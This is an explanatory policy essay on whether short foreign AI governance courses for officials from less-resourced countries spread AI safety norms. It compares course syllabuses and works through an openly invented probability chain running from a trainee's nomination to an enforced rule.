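# Do foreign training programs spread AI safety norms to less-resourced governments?

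## How a course abroad could change a rule at home

AI governance is the body of laws, institutions and standards through which governments and companies control artificial intelligence. Many countries are writing their first AI rules, often with only a handful of civil servants who know the technology. Foreign governments, United Nations bodies and universities offer to train officials from these countries in short courses, which last from a few days to a few weeks. These courses are one form of technical assistance, which also includes resident advisers, help with legal drafting, and equipment. The government that sends the officials is called the recipient government.

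It is an open question whether these courses change the rules that recipient governments later write, or, more narrowly, whether they spread expectations about AI safety. No known study measures the effect of an AI course on an AI rule. The evidence is indirect and comes from experiments with policymakers, past foreign training in intellectual property and competition law, and the wording of AI rules in the countries that send trainees.

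One such course comes from the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), the UN agency for telecommunications. In a circular to its member states, ITU (2026) offered 30 seats in Geneva from 14 to 18 September 2026, with European Union funding. The offer covered tuition, lodging and most meals, but participants or their employers had to pay for airfare and any visa fee. Participants were to finish the week with a five-year AI governance action plan for their own institutions.

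Such a plan could matter in Malawi. Its ICT minister, Shadric Namalomba, announced in 2026 that the government was drafting a national AI strategy as groundwork for an AI law, and that the bill should reach parliament before December, according to Telecompaper's *Malawi drafts AI Bill*. Suppose one of the 30 seats went to an official in his ministry, who spent five days in Geneva and then went back to work on the draft with her action plan. Many more things would have to go right before the course changed what companies in Malawi must do.

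### Safety norms and responsible-AI norms

Much depends on what she learned, because courses teach two kinds of norms with overlapping names. An AI safety norm is an expectation about preventing serious harm from highly capable AI. A hypothetical rule based on such a norm might require companies to test a general-purpose model (one that can do many tasks and that other products run on) for dangerous abilities before releasing it, and to report serious incidents to a regulator within 15 days.

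A responsible-AI norm is an expectation about fairness, privacy, transparency or ethical use. Nigeria's draft bill HB.942 is an example. According to *The Global Majority in International AI Governance* (Okolo and Raji, 2026), it would require AI systems to respect human rights, privacy and data protection law, to be transparent and fair, and to avoid discrimination. Zimbabwe's national AI charter, a set of ethical principles that the cabinet approved in November 2026, is another example, according to *Zimbabwe’s Cabinet Approves National AI Charter* (Whitehead, 2026). HB.942 also mentions safety, in the general sense of protecting the public, so sorting these texts by searching for that word would misclassify it.

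Syllabuses can also blur the distinction between AI safety and AI ethics. The outline of the Geneva course, ITU's *AI governance in practice*, lists "AI safety frameworks" as a means of resolving ethical dilemmas. An official could therefore take a course with safety in its syllabus, then go home and write a good clause on biased hiring software, in which case the course would have changed a rule without spreading a safety norm.

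### From nomination to enforcement

The first step is choosing who attends. ITU asked applicants for a degree, fluent English and some interest or involvement in AI policy, ethics or digital transformation, and it accepted company staff and civil society groups as well as officials. Someone who will never work on an AI bill could meet all of these conditions. The World Bank's *Using Training to Build Capacity for Development* (2008) evaluated the bank's own training through surveys in six countries and fieldwork in four more. It found that courses often missed what participants and their organisations needed, according to *Training for nothing* (2008), a summary by the Bretton Woods Project, which monitors the bank. Nomination also raises a selection problem, because a ministry that already plans to regulate may be the most likely to send someone.

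She or her ministry, which has little money for regulation, must then pay her airfare to the course, and her visa may arrive late or not at all. ITU also required trainees to finish five online modules, with a score of at least 80 percent, before the week in Geneva.

Once there, she has to change her mind about something. The World Bank evaluators used a standard scale for judging training, which runs from whether participants liked the course, to whether they learned anything, to whether they behaved differently afterwards. Most of the bank's training produced learning, but only about half of it led to substantial changes in behaviour at work or in an organisation's capacity, according to the passage of the evaluation that The Communication Initiative reproduces. Even if the Malawian official learns exactly how the EU sorts AI systems by risk, she may still think that her country needs no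 such law.

If she is convinced, she must still return to a post where she can act on what she learned, and stay in it. Promotion, a routine transfer or a better-paid job with an international body would each take her away from the bill, and a good course certificate may make all three more likely. Even if she stays, the training may go unused. The Bretton Woods Project also reported weak incentives for trainees to apply what they had learned and for employers to make use of it.

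She may also return too late to influence the bill. The Geneva course was due to end on 18 September, and the minister wanted the bill in parliament before December, which leaves about ten weeks. By then the main choices may be settled, and the ministry may only be correcting the text. But a delay can help a trainee. South Africa's draft AI policy collapsed in 2026, and *'We Didn't Interrogate the Bibliography'* (Whitehead, 2026) reported that the redraft was slipping to March 2027. An official there who came home too late for the first draft would have had a second chance to contribute.

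Many people can shape a draft that is still open to change, and a mid-ranking official with a week's training may find that a consultant is writing it. *Foreign training of government officers and public sector capacity in Pakistan*, a working paper based on 102 interviews, mostly with civil servants who had trained abroad, found that the government often filled gaps in capacity with private consultants or donors' technical assistance, and that donors sometimes weakened local policymaking in the process. In *Gabon Moves to Finalise National AI Strategy for 2026–2030*, Whitehead (2026) reported that development partners reviewed the country's draft strategy alongside officials in November 2026.

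Getting a rule enacted is a separate difficulty. Nigeria's House of Representatives gave four consolidated AI bills, including HB.942, a second reading on 3 December 2024, and Okolo and Raji still describe them as pending. Many governments never attempt a legally binding rule and instead adopt a strategy or voluntary code. Kinfe Yilma and Grace Mutung'u, in allAfrica's *AI Regulation in Africa* (2026), count over a dozen African states that have adopted some kind of national AI policy since Mauritius published the first strategy in 2018. Kenya and Ethiopia have gone further and tabled draft AI laws.

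The last step is enforcement. A parliament can adopt a rule on paper without the staff, money or intent to apply it, part of a wider pattern that development scholars call isomorphic mimicry. According to Okolo and Raji, critics of Kenya's 2023 robotics and AI bill complained that it lacked effective enforcement mechanisms. Safety rules are even harder for a small regulator to enforce, because the companies that build the most capable models are mostly in the United States and China.

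### A worked example

To illustrate the chain with numbers, suppose ministries have picked 30 officials for a course, each from a different country. The Geneva course is similar, and its October 2025 edition drew 33 people from 31 countries, according to *Capacity Development for Digital Transformation*, a notice from the EU's diplomatic service, the EEAS. The probabilities below are invented, and each is the chance that a link holds if all earlier links have held.

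| Link | Invented probability | Expected number left, from 30 |
|---|---|---|
| Nomination: the official works on AI policy | 0.80 | 24 |
| Attendance: she completes the course | 0.90 | 21.6 |
| Changed belief about what the law should require | 0.50 | 10.8 |
| Return to a relevant post | 0.60 | 6.5 |
| Drafting still open | 0.40 | 2.6 |
| Influence over the text | 0.25 | 0.65 |
| Enactment | 0.50 | 0.32 |
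| Enforcement | 0.50 | 0.16 |

On these figures, each of the 30 officials has a 0.54 percent chance of producing an enforced rule. A course therefore yields an average of 0.16 enforced rules, or about one for every six courses. The chance that at least one of the 30 succeeds is 1 − 0.9946³⁰, about 15 percent.

If only the chance of influence over the text rises, from 0.25 to 0.35, the yield goes up by 40 percent, to 0.23. The same ten-point improvement in attendance, from 0.90 to 1.00, adds only 11 percent. A ten-point gain raises the yield most at the least likely step, but a course organiser has far more control over attendance than over who drafts a bill in Lilongwe.

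The example also bears on how to allocate seats. With one trainee per country, the chance that a ministry ends up with a convinced official in the right post is 0.8 × 0.9 × 0.5 × 0.6, or about 22 percent. Sending three trainees from the same ministry would raise it to about 52 percent if their outcomes were independent. But 30 seats would then cover ten countries instead of 30, and the expected number of ministries with at least one convinced official would fall from 6.5 to 5.2. Concentrating the seats is better only if colleagues who return together have more influence than they would separately. That seems plausible, since a lone enthusiast is easy to ignore, but this calculation doesn't test it.

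Jeffrey Pressman and Aaron Wildavsky made this kind of multiplication famous in *Implementation*, their book on why public programmes fail. A programme that needs many approvals is unlikely to succeed even if each approval is likely. Bowen (1982), in *The Pressman-Wildavsky Paradox*, added conditional probabilities and alternative routes to success, and reached a much more optimistic result. Alexander (1989), in *Improbable Implementation*, found that the original result depended on its assumptions and that its probabilities had no empirical basis. The probabilities in the table above have no empirical basis either.

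Bowen's point about conditional probabilities matters here because the links are not independent. A minister who wants an AI law will send the person drafting it on the course, keep the draft moving, listen to her when she returns and push the bill through parliament. Suppose that ten of the 30 countries have such a minister, and that in those ten the last three links before enforcement (open drafting, influence and enactment) have probabilities of 0.8, 0.5 and 0.8. In the other 20 countries, the probabilities are 0.2, 0.125 and 0.35. The averages across all 30 countries still match those in the table, but the expected number of enforced rules more than doubles, from 0.16 to 0.36.

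About 95 percent of that yield comes from the ten countries whose ministers wanted a law anyway. A sponsor who counted rules after the course would see a success, but could not tell from the count how many would have appeared without the course.

### The second route

The course may also work through the people the official met, whereas the chain covers only what she learned that week. ITU builds exchange between participants into the programme and says it aims to create a global community of practitioners. Eight months later, if the Malawian official is stuck on a definition, she might write to a tutor or to a classmate in Nairobi who has already drafted one. She could do this even if nothing in Geneva had changed her mind. If she has moved to another ministry, she can pass the contact on to her successor.

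In *An Integrated Model of Legal Transplantation*, Jean-Frédéric Morin and Richard Gold studied how US-style intellectual property law spread to 121 developing countries between 1995 and 2008. They counted the training events each country received and ignored how many days each event lasted, because they wanted to capture the networks that training creates.

The figures in the worked example are all invented. If contacts from the course gave a separate, independent 10 percent chance of an enforced rule, the chance of at least one such rule would rise from 15 percent to about 23 percent.

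### Five ways to the same clause

If Malawi's law ended up resembling another country's, political scientists could describe what happened as policy transfer or policy diffusion. Policy transfer is one country's use of rules, institutions or ideas from another. Policy diffusion is a pattern across many countries, in which one government's choice makes other governments more likely to make the same choice. Fabrizio Gilardi's review, *Transnational diffusion*, treats diffusion as a consequence of interdependence between countries.

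*The International Diffusion of Liberalism* (2006), by Beth Simmons, Frank Dobbin and Geoffrey Garrett, names coercion, competition, learning and emulation as causes of policy diffusion. The usual list comes from the same three scholars' 2007 review of the field. Socialization is a fifth cause, and it matters for courses in particular.

- Learning: a government adopts a rule because evidence has changed its belief about what the rule does.
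- Emulation: a government adopts a rule because respected others have it, whatever its effects.
- Socialization: officials come to hold the beliefs and standards of a foreign professional community through contact with it, and then want the rules which that community favours.
- Coercion: a government adopts a rule because a stronger party threatens a loss, such as the end of a trade preference.
- Competition: a government adopts a rule to keep up with rival countries in attracting trade, investment or reputation.

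Learning is the cause that course organisers would presumably most like to claim. In the conclusion to a later book on the subject, however, Garrett, Dobbin and Simmons judged that the textbook version of learning requires governments to gather and weigh more information than they can manage. The book's case studies gave strong support to competition and emulation as causes.

Authors use "emulation" in two senses, and confusing them can reverse the meaning of a finding. Simmons, Dobbin and Garrett use it for copying what looks proper. Morin and Gold use it for lawmakers looking abroad for a solution that works, which the list above calls learning. So when Morin and Gold expect emulation to play only a small part in the spread of intellectual property law, they mean that the search for effective solutions matters little, not that governments seldom copy for the sake of appearances. They also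 add contractualization, in which a government accepts a foreign rule as part of a treaty bargain, and concede that the line between this and coercion is blurry.

Suppose Malawi's bill contained the 15-day incident-reporting clause from earlier, matching a foreign law word for word. The official may have seen evidence in Geneva that incident reports help regulators find faulty systems. The ministry may have included the clause because modern AI laws seem to have one. A week among regulators and a year of messages afterwards may have left the official feeling that any competent colleague would include it. A lender may have made it a condition of a digital infrastructure loan. Or Kenya may have had a similar clause, and the ministry may have feared losing investors to Nairobi. These causes can also work in sequence. Morin and Gold argue that when a rule runs against the adopter's interests,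 pressure tends to start the process and the other mechanisms then largely take over.

All of these histories end in the same sentence of the bill, and so might one without diffusion. Das and Guha (2026), in *A Global Comparison of Schemas, Transparency, and Interoperability in Public-Sector AI Registers*, examined 8,368 entries from public lists of government AI systems covering 72 countries. They warn that similar designs can arise because governments face similar problems or draw on the same limited vocabulary. They argue that identifying a mechanism requires evidence of a relationship between the adopters, such as a template passed directly from one to the other, technical assistance, a shared professional network, or the drafters' own design decisions. In Malawi's case, the most useful evidence would be dated drafts of the bill, which could be compared with the timing of the week in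 Geneva.

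## The courses on offer and what they teach about safety

The incident-reporting clause in Malawi's bill could have come from a week in Geneva only if someone there discussed incident reporting. AI courses for foreign officials vary a good deal in content, partly because some are for people who write rules and others are for people who buy or build AI systems.

### Courses from UN bodies, Europe and a development bank

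ITU runs versions of the Geneva course in several countries. The Delhi version had almost the same outline and was also funded by Global Gateway, the EU's programme of investment in infrastructure abroad. For São Paulo, ITU listed a 44-hour version. Miriam Stankovich, an AI adviser, is a tutor on all three, and Nikola Neftenov joins her in Geneva and Delhi. The Geneva version takes 42.5 hours, of which the five online modules take at most two and a half, leaving about eight hours a day in the classroom.

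Because the syllabus is reused in this way, it reaches more officials than 30 seats suggest. If ITU added a session on testing general-purpose models, officials from several dozen countries would take it within a year or two. A shared syllabus could also help trace a rule to its origin. Trainees in Geneva write an "AI Sandbox Playbook", a plan for a regulatory sandbox, which lets companies try out products under a regulator's supervision. If several trainees' countries adopted sandbox rules with the same unusual details, that would suggest the rules came from this exercise.

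UNESCO, the UN agency for education, science and culture, taught a course with ITU in Nairobi from 19 to 22 May 2026, again with EU money. ITU planned 32 hours of teaching for 30 people and asked for fluent English and either a relevant degree or two years' work on public-sector technology. The material came from a master's programme that universities in Madrid and Milan had run with EU support. The participants came from 20 countries, according to the Joint SDG Fund's *Global Training in Kenya Strengthens Public Sector Leadership for AI* (2026). They included a legislator from El Salvador, who may well vote on an AI law, as well as a licensing manager from Pakistan's technology-zones authority, an official from Madagascar's digital governance unit and an economist from a Vietnamese university, who almost certainly won't vote on one. Kenya is also training far more people through an online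 course from UNESCO and Oxford University, and aims to reach 20,000 officials by 2027.

The African Development Bank launched free, self-paced online training in September 2026 with the UN Development Programme, Google and Apolitical, a learning platform for civil servants (allAfrica, *African Development Bank Group and Partners Launch Free AI Training*, 2026). Stanford University's online arm and Bocconi's business school in Milan developed the courses, which cover AI fundamentals, leadership and procurement. Google and Apolitical supply the platform and content. Enrolment is open to serving officials who work on AI in public services, digital infrastructure, public-private partnerships or innovation, but the eligibility criteria do not list regulation.

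Two courses in Manila were much more closely tied to the writing of an actual law. APCICT, a UN training centre for Asia and the Pacific, taught the first to an invited group from 13 to 15 January 2026, at the request of the Philippine Senate. The course, *AI Essentials for Policymakers and Civil Servants*, covered trustworthy AI and prompt engineering, the skill of writing good instructions for AI systems. The London School of Economics (LSE) ran the second in February with the UK Foreign Office. Its sessions concentrated on the AI bills then before the Senate and the House of Representatives, according to LSE (2026).

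In March, the LSE team held workshops at the Mexican Senate, with a delegation of Colombian experts, and at the British Embassy in Brasília, with officials and others from Brazil, Argentina and Chile. The Brazilian group included staff of the data protection authority, which would likely be the main AI regulator under Brazil's pending bill. LSE's announcement doesn't give the number of participants or the length of the workshops.

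The Manila and Brasília courses had a big advantage over Geneva in the chain from nomination to enforcement, because the organisers knew that drafting was still under way and that participants could influence it. But these courses also show the selection problem most clearly. The Philippine Senate asked for training when it already had bills to consider, so an AI law in the Philippines would be weak evidence that the training had led to it.

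### China's workshops and the 5,000 places

China's main series of courses began in 2024, after the UN General Assembly adopted a resolution China had initiated on AI capacity-building. Capacity-building is the usual diplomatic term for training and other help with skills and institutions. The first workshop was meant to help representatives from developing countries understand trends in AI technology, according to Global Times' *China, UN aim to bridge global AI development gap through capacity building*.

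Tsinghua University in Beijing hosted the second workshop in May 2025, a six-day event with 37 representatives from 35 developing countries, according to China Daily (2025). East China Normal University in Shanghai hosted the third in October 2025, with officials from more than 20 countries, according to *The 3rd Workshop on AI Capacity Building Held in Shanghai* (China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, 2025). Participants also visited an AI research institute in the city, and CGTN (2025), a Chinese state broadcaster, reported that the programme highlighted China's uses of AI in healthcare.

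The scale of the plans changed in July 2026, when President Xi Jinping promised developing countries 5,000 places in AI training and seminars over the next five years, according to Xinhua's *China to provide 5,000 AI training opportunities for developing countries* (2026). The fourth workshop ran at Peking University from 7 to 12 September, seven weeks after the pledge. The foreign ministry presented it as a prompt first step on that pledge, according to Legal Daily's *外交部介绍中方举办新一期人工智能能力建设研讨班情况* (in Chinese). Global Times' *China to work with all parties to ensure AI delivers sustainable value* (2026) reported that representatives of 37 countries attended the discussions and site visits.

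The pledge comes to 1,000 places a year. At about 37 people per workshop, China would need 27 workshops a year to fill them, and it has held four since 2024. Most of the places will therefore have to come from other kinds of training. Xi's announcement did not reserve them for people who write rules, so engineers, company managers and university staff could fill many of them.

Other Chinese bodies already run such courses. The science ministry hosted one in Shanghai from 11 to 25 April 2026 for 21 people from 12 countries, including Ethiopia, Kenya and Rwanda, according to CGAIG (2026), an AI governance centre linked to Fudan University. The World Internet Conference, an international organisation based in Beijing, held a training event in Xi'an in July 2026 on AI in digital trade. Officials and industry leaders attended, according to China Daily (2026).

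The UN Department of Economic and Social Affairs (UN DESA) and the Chinese government have also planned an invitation-only, five-day study tour in Hangzhou for about 20 senior officials from Africa and the Asia-Pacific region. According to Digital Watch's *UN DESA launches AI governance workshop for Africa and Asia-Pacific officials*, the agenda includes regulatory frameworks, coordination between institutions, and China's experience of using AI to help small businesses and reduce poverty. Of the Chinese programmes with a published agenda, this one is the most clearly about governance.

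Chinese officials attach a political message to this training. Asked about China's progress report on capacity-building in October 2026, foreign ministry spokesperson Guo Jiakun said every country has a right to the basic capabilities for independent AI development and to a path that suits its own conditions, according to People's Daily Online's *China welcomes more countries to explore pathways for AI capacity-building cooperation* (2026). At Peking University, Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin warned against letting a few countries and companies monopolise AI resources, but added that countries also need to get better at governing AI.

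This is also a norm, about who should have AI, and it is separate from safety and responsible-AI norms. Some participants arrive sympathetic to it. At the opening, Renan Gaya, who directs AI work at Brazil's public-services ministry, warned of new forms of technological dependence and praised China for sharing open-source models, according to China Daily's *Harnessing AI to narrow world tech gap* (2026). An official could return from Beijing with a firm view about access to AI without having formed any view about how to test it.

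Brazil also shows how hard it would be to separate one provider's influence from another's. Within six months, Brazilian officials attended British workshops in Brasília and a Chinese one in Beijing, and ITU has offered its course in São Paulo. Participants from Pakistan attended the science ministry's course in Shanghai in April 2026 and the UNESCO and ITU course in Nairobi in May. A study that divided countries into those trained by China and those trained by Europe would have to put Brazil and Pakistan in both groups.

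### Two outlines, session by session

One of the Chinese courses with a detailed outline appears on ITU's training platform. ITU advertised it as a free, 27-hour online course for up to 70 people, running from 25 May to 5 June 2026. It is open to engineers and company employees as well as officials. One of the two coordinators works at the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a government research institute. The nine instructors include staff from the AI company SenseTime, Alibaba Cloud and China Telecom.

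The table sets two of its ten sessions beside each day in Geneva.

| Geneva, five days | CAICT online course, ten sessions |
|---|---|
| Day 1: why governance matters, the life cycle of an AI system, role-play as different interest groups | Sessions 1 and 2: how machine learning works, computing needs, open-source tools |
| Day 2: bias, opacity, misuse such as deepfake scams, environmental trade-offs | Sessions 3 and 4: choosing uses in health, education and climate; partnerships with industry; affordable products |
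| Day 3: cyber risks, data governance, "AI safety frameworks", designing a sandbox | Sessions 5 and 6: adoption in sectors such as farming and healthcare; AI for science |
| Day 4: the EU AI Act, rights-based frameworks, simulated talks between countries | Sessions 7 and 8: standards, bias and accountability; business leadership and markets |
| Day 5: a five-year governance roadmap | Sessions 9 and 10: workshop on a project proposal; closing |

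The courses differ most in their final assignments, which are worth 40 percent of the grade in both. Geneva trainees submit a written reflection and the roadmap, a plan for governing AI that they take home, while CAICT trainees take home a proposal for an "inclusive AI solution", which is a plan for deploying AI. The CAICT course does cover responsible AI, mainly in its session on standards, where participants evaluate ethical frameworks for reducing bias and making systems transparent and accountable.

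Neither outline mentions testing models for dangerous abilities before release, or reporting serious incidents. Geneva comes closest on the fourth day, when trainees work with the EU AI Act. That law requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to test them, reduce the risk of large-scale harm and report serious incidents to the authorities. But the more detailed Delhi outline shows that trainees practise applying a different part of the Act, which covers "high-risk AI systems" used for purposes such as hiring and credit scoring.

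The five online modules before the Geneva week have the same emphasis, and none is about highly capable AI. They cover bias in hiring and healthcare, patients' consent to the use of their data, differences between national rules, and the ethics of a hospital screening tool.

### How much of each course is about safety

The table below roughly estimates the shares by assigning every item in a published outline to the category that fits best and weighting all items equally. The items are learning outcomes for Geneva and the CAICT course, agenda lines for Nairobi, and individual lectures for the science ministry's course in Shanghai. CGAIG's account of the Shanghai course describes 17 lectures. The "other" column holds general regulatory skills, technical basics, technical standards, broad strategy and group-work methods.

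| Course | Items | AI safety | Responsible AI | Using AI in government | Industry and applications | Other |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ITU, Geneva | 41 | 10% | 27% | 0% | 0% | 63% |
| UNESCO and ITU, Nairobi | 16 | 0% | 13% | 63% | 0% | 25% |
| Science ministry, Shanghai | 17 | 6% | 0% | 6% | 59% | 29% |
| CAICT, online | 20 | 0% | 20% | 0% | 40% | 40% |

The percentages are rounded, so the Nairobi row adds up to 101.

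The figures in the safety column use a broad definition of safety. Only one of Geneva's four safety items names AI safety frameworks, and the other three concern cyber risks and misuse. Under the strict definition of an AI safety norm, which excludes those three, Geneva's share falls to about 2 percent, or one hour of a 40-hour week instead of four.

The only safety item in the Shanghai course was a lecture by Yao Xu of Fudan University on balancing development and security in China's AI governance. Chinese uses one word, *anquan*, for both safety and security, so it is unclear from the English summary whether he discussed model testing, protection against foreign threats or social stability. The course also had a strand called "AI safety and governance", but it consisted of one lecture on using AI in public administration and another on information management. Sorting courses by session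 title would therefore have wrongly counted that strand as safety teaching.

The Nairobi course mostly taught officials to design public services that use AI. Participants picked a policy problem, turned users' needs into requirements and presented a finished concept on the last day. The one governance module covered ethics, human rights and regulatory approaches around the world, and a later session covered how to assess a system's impact.

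The Shanghai lectures were mostly about industry. They covered steel production, seismic exploration, machine vision and business models for AI smartphones, and participants visited Ant Group, a financial technology company. The speakers included people from ByteDance, the phone maker OPPO and the AI company MiniMax. Companies also contribute to the Western courses, as Google does by supplying content for the African Development Bank's training, but officials in Shanghai heard directly from firms that might want to sell to their countries.

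### What an outline leaves out

These estimates could be wrong because learning outcomes don't take equal time. A course designer may write six outcomes for a morning and one for a whole afternoon. Another reader would also sort some items differently. For example, trainees in Geneva build an "AI Risk Radar", a chart of the risks that matter most in their country. The table counts it under responsible AI because the Delhi outline lists its topics as bias, transparency, security and sustainability. Moving it to safety would raise Geneva's share from 10 to 12 percent.

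Tutors can also depart from the outline, for example by skipping a session when the morning runs late, and trainees bring their own questions. Group work takes up much of the Geneva and Nairobi courses, and what a group discusses depends on who is in it. A participant who had just read about an AI agent breaking into a government database could turn an afternoon on cyber risks into a discussion of dangerous capabilities. These changes don't appear in an outline.

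The table supports a claim about these four courses, but not about Chinese and European training in general. The Shanghai programme belongs to a science ministry scheme for technical training, and the CAICT course is for people with an engineering background, so neither was likely to spend most of its time on regulation. The Geneva course was about governance from the start. The Hangzhou study tour or the foreign ministry's workshops would be a fairer match for it, but the public accounts of those describe themes, visits and speeches without listing individual sessions.

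It also leaves out providers whose main purpose is safety. AI Safety Asia, a non-profit that promotes AI safety in the region, might well devote most of a course to the subject. If there are many such courses, the average share of safety teaching is higher than in these four outlines.

Still, the outlines help show what a course does not focus on. ITU has reason to list what it considers important, to attract applicants and to satisfy the EU as funder. None of the 41 learning outcomes mentions model testing, so it is probably not a main topic of the Geneva week.

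### Whether general competence is enough

A course can spread only the norms it teaches, so the worked example's average of 0.16 enforced rules per course, which counts rules of any kind, is too high for safety rules alone. If trainees' beliefs changed in proportion to the time spent on each subject, and safety took up 10 percent of the course, the average would fall to 0.016 enforced safety rules, or about one for every 60 courses. On the narrow count of safety content, it would be one for every 250. The proportional assumption is crude, because an hour on deepfake fraud might stay with an official longer than a day on ethical frameworks, but that hour would have to be many times as persuasive as the rest of the week to make up the difference.

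People who run these courses could reply that safety content matters less than general competence. A ministry with few specialists may be unable to write or supervise any technical rule. An official who understands the life cycle of an AI system, can design a sandbox and has practised negotiating a definition will be able to handle a safety clause from a regional body or trading partner. Safety practice also changes quickly, so a 2024 lesson on testing methods would already be out of date, but the ability to read a technical document would still be useful. In its account of the Nairobi course, the Joint SDG Fund makes the similar point that governments need institutions and skilled staff as well as technology. The Vietnamese economist on that course said it had strengthened his view of AI governance as a kind of institutional infrastructure.

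This reply has some merit, especially for Geneva. Much of the 63 percent under "other" there is practice in making rules, such as comparing legal approaches, drafting the core of a national framework and defending it to colleagues. Those skills would carry over to a safety rule. The reply is weaker for the other three courses. In the CAICT course, "other" is mainly neural networks, computing needs and the closing session. Nairobi's graduates should be better at planning an AI service for a court or a clinic, but it's hard to see how that alone would lead them to ask whether the underlying model had been tested.

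Officials can also use the same general skills to write a safety rule, a rule on biased hiring software or a tax break for data centres. In a ministry with two people working on AI, the choice of subject matters as much as the quality of the drafting. The Joint SDG Fund published comments from five Nairobi participants, who mentioned ethics, human oversight, public infrastructure and the role of policymakers, but not testing or serious harm. The organisers chose those comments, so they show what the organisers valued as much as what the participants learned.

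A small country may need only a modest amount of safety teaching, however. Malawi has no company building highly capable models, and its regulator will probably never test one. The useful norms for such a country might be a duty on suppliers to report serious incidents, a rule for accepting test results from better-equipped regulators abroad, and a contact to call when something goes wrong. A good tutor could explain all of that in an afternoon. The low shares in the table would matter less to such a country if the few hours on safety covered these norms, but the three other safety items in Geneva are about cyber risks and deepfake scams.

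Researchers could test the competence reply by following the people who took the Geneva course. If general skills matter most, their ministries should later handle safety clauses better than similar ministries that sent nobody, even though the course barely covered safety. If course content matters most, the participants' influence should show up in clauses on bias, data and sandboxes, and their ministries should be no further along on safety than the others.

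## The view that officials learn and apply what they learn

The argument that general competence will carry over into safety rules is part of a broader view that officials apply at home what they learn on courses. Course providers mostly hold this view, and UN officials and scientists supply much of the argument for it. Okolo and Raji share part of it, since they want governments to build more expertise in AI policy, but they also worry that Western frameworks crowd out local priorities. The view matters most to groups that specifically promote safety, such as AI Safety Asia. A non-profit can't pressure governments by withdrawing trade preferences, so it has little reason to train officials if they don't learn from courses.

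The argument has four premises:

1. Governments need specialist knowledge to write good AI rules.
2. Governments with few specialist staff lack that knowledge.
3. A short course can supply enough of it to matter.
4. Officials with few fixed opinions on a new subject will change their minds when they hear good arguments.

If all four hold, trained officials will go home wanting different, and probably better, rules. To change the rules, they will still need a draft that is open to revision and a minister who listens to them.

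### What officials need to know, and what a week can teach

"The world cannot govern what it cannot understand," UN Secretary-General António Guterres said in a United Nations press release (2026). Drafting even one clause takes knowledge. Officials writing a rule on reporting serious incidents have to decide whether a chatbot's wrong advice on a drug dose counts as an incident if nobody took the drug, whether the developer or the hospital reports it, and when the 15-day reporting period begins. Okolo and Raji find gaps of this kind in Nigeria's HB.942, which calls for risk assessment but doesn't sort risks into levels and lacks technical specifications.

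There is also good evidence that governments lack this knowledge. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026), a UN body of 40 experts, cited a UN estimate that 118 countries, mostly in the global South, take no part in the main discussions of AI governance. Fewer than a third of developing countries have a national AI strategy. But the panel found that most governments in advanced economies lack the technical staff to keep up with AI, so some trainers come from countries with a milder form of the same problem.

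The premise that a short course can fill the gap is much weaker. The panel suggested building governance capacity through national and regional AI safety institutes and technical secondments for regulators, and building talent through systematic retraining of public servants. All of these take longer than a week. A course provider could answer that an official doesn't need to become an engineer to question a supplier.

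The British programme in Manila is a good example of what a few days of training can do. LSE staff planned the sessions with UK officials based in the country, and participants discussed whether Philippine institutions were ready for the proposed laws and whether the bills fitted existing legislation. Participants already knew their institutions and laws, so the tutors only had to teach them about AI. They could not have learned to assess a highly capable model in the same time.

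### Lesson-drawing as a procedure

In *What is Lesson-Drawing?* (1991), the political scientist Richard Rose described learning from a foreign rule as a procedure with several steps. Officials scan programmes in other places, build a model of how one of them works, compare the conditions it depends on with their own, and adapt it. Finally, they estimate what would happen if they adopted the result at home, which Rose calls prospective evaluation.

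Suppose the Malawian official applies this to incident reporting. Her scan turns up the EU AI Act, which the panel notes will require providers of high-risk AI systems to report serious incidents. She models the rule as a chain of causes. A company notices a fault because it monitors its product after selling it. It reports the fault because it fears a fine and wants to keep selling in Europe. An authority then reads the report, investigates, and can order the company to fix the system.

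Malawi has less leverage because its market is small, so a foreign developer could ignore its regulator or leave. A ministry with two people working on AI can't investigate much. The faults may also differ. The panel gives the example of an AI-powered scam in East Africa that runs through mobile money services in local languages, which safeguards designed elsewhere may not catch.

So the official adapts the rule. She requires the banks and ministries that use AI in Malawi to report, because the regulator can reach them. She also asks foreign suppliers to send Malawi a copy of any report they file in Europe. Then she estimates how many reports would arrive each year and who would read them. If there would be 400 reports and nobody to read them, she revises the rule again.

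Tutors do some of an official's searching for her when they choose which laws to teach, which could save her weeks. Their choice also narrows her options, because a course that teaches only the EU AI Act leaves out other laws she might have considered. Rose observed that governments don't normally look for new ideas until they are dissatisfied with the way things are. The Philippine Senate was already considering bills when it asked for help. By contrast, an official who applies for a course in Geneva because her ministry received a circular may be taught a solution before she has identified a problem.

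In a paper on how context limits lesson-drawing, Rose warned that developing countries often mistakenly study rich countries' current policies instead of what those countries did to become rich. AI law has almost no history to study, but other kinds of safety law do. Malawi could learn more from how a small aviation authority first set up accident reporting than from the latest guidance from Brussels.

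### When persuasion works

An official can complete a training program and still believe what she believed before. In *International Institutions and Socialization in Europe*, the political scientist Jeffrey Checkel (2005) studied how contact with international institutions changes officials, and separated those who learn to play an expected role from those whom an argument has convinced. An official who uses the right vocabulary in a simulated negotiation may only be playing a role. Checkel treats persuasion as a kind of socialization, but an official persuaded by an argument about what a rule does has also learned something.

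Checkel set out conditions that make persuasion more likely, both there and in his earlier article *Why Comply?*. A short AI course meets some of them better than others.

- The listener faces a new and uncertain situation, and so has a reason to think about new information. AI policy fits this very well, especially in a ministry that is writing its first rule.
- The listener has few ingrained beliefs that conflict with the message. This is often true of AI itself, but AI policy touches older disputes. A trade official may have believed for 20 years that regulation drives investors away, and a week on AI won't necessarily change that.
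- The persuader is a respected member of a group that the listener belongs to or wants to join. Here the courses are weaker. One of Checkel's cases was Ukraine, which could join the Council of Europe and did. Malawi can't join the EU. A regulator from Nairobi might be more persuasive than a consultant from Geneva, which is a point in favour of courses with participants from neighbouring countries.
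- The persuader argues seriously and doesn't lecture or make demands. Role-play and group drafting suit this condition, and so did the Latin American workshops, where LSE staff used lectures as a starting point for discussion. The science ministry's 17 lectures in Shanghai suit it less.
- The conversation takes place in private, away from politics. A classroom in Geneva is a long way from the minister. Sessions on live bills in Manila are not.

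The last condition creates a trade-off, because the courses closest to the drafting of a law also have participants with positions to defend. For example, a senator's adviser who has already promised a company that the bill will regulate lightly is hard to persuade.

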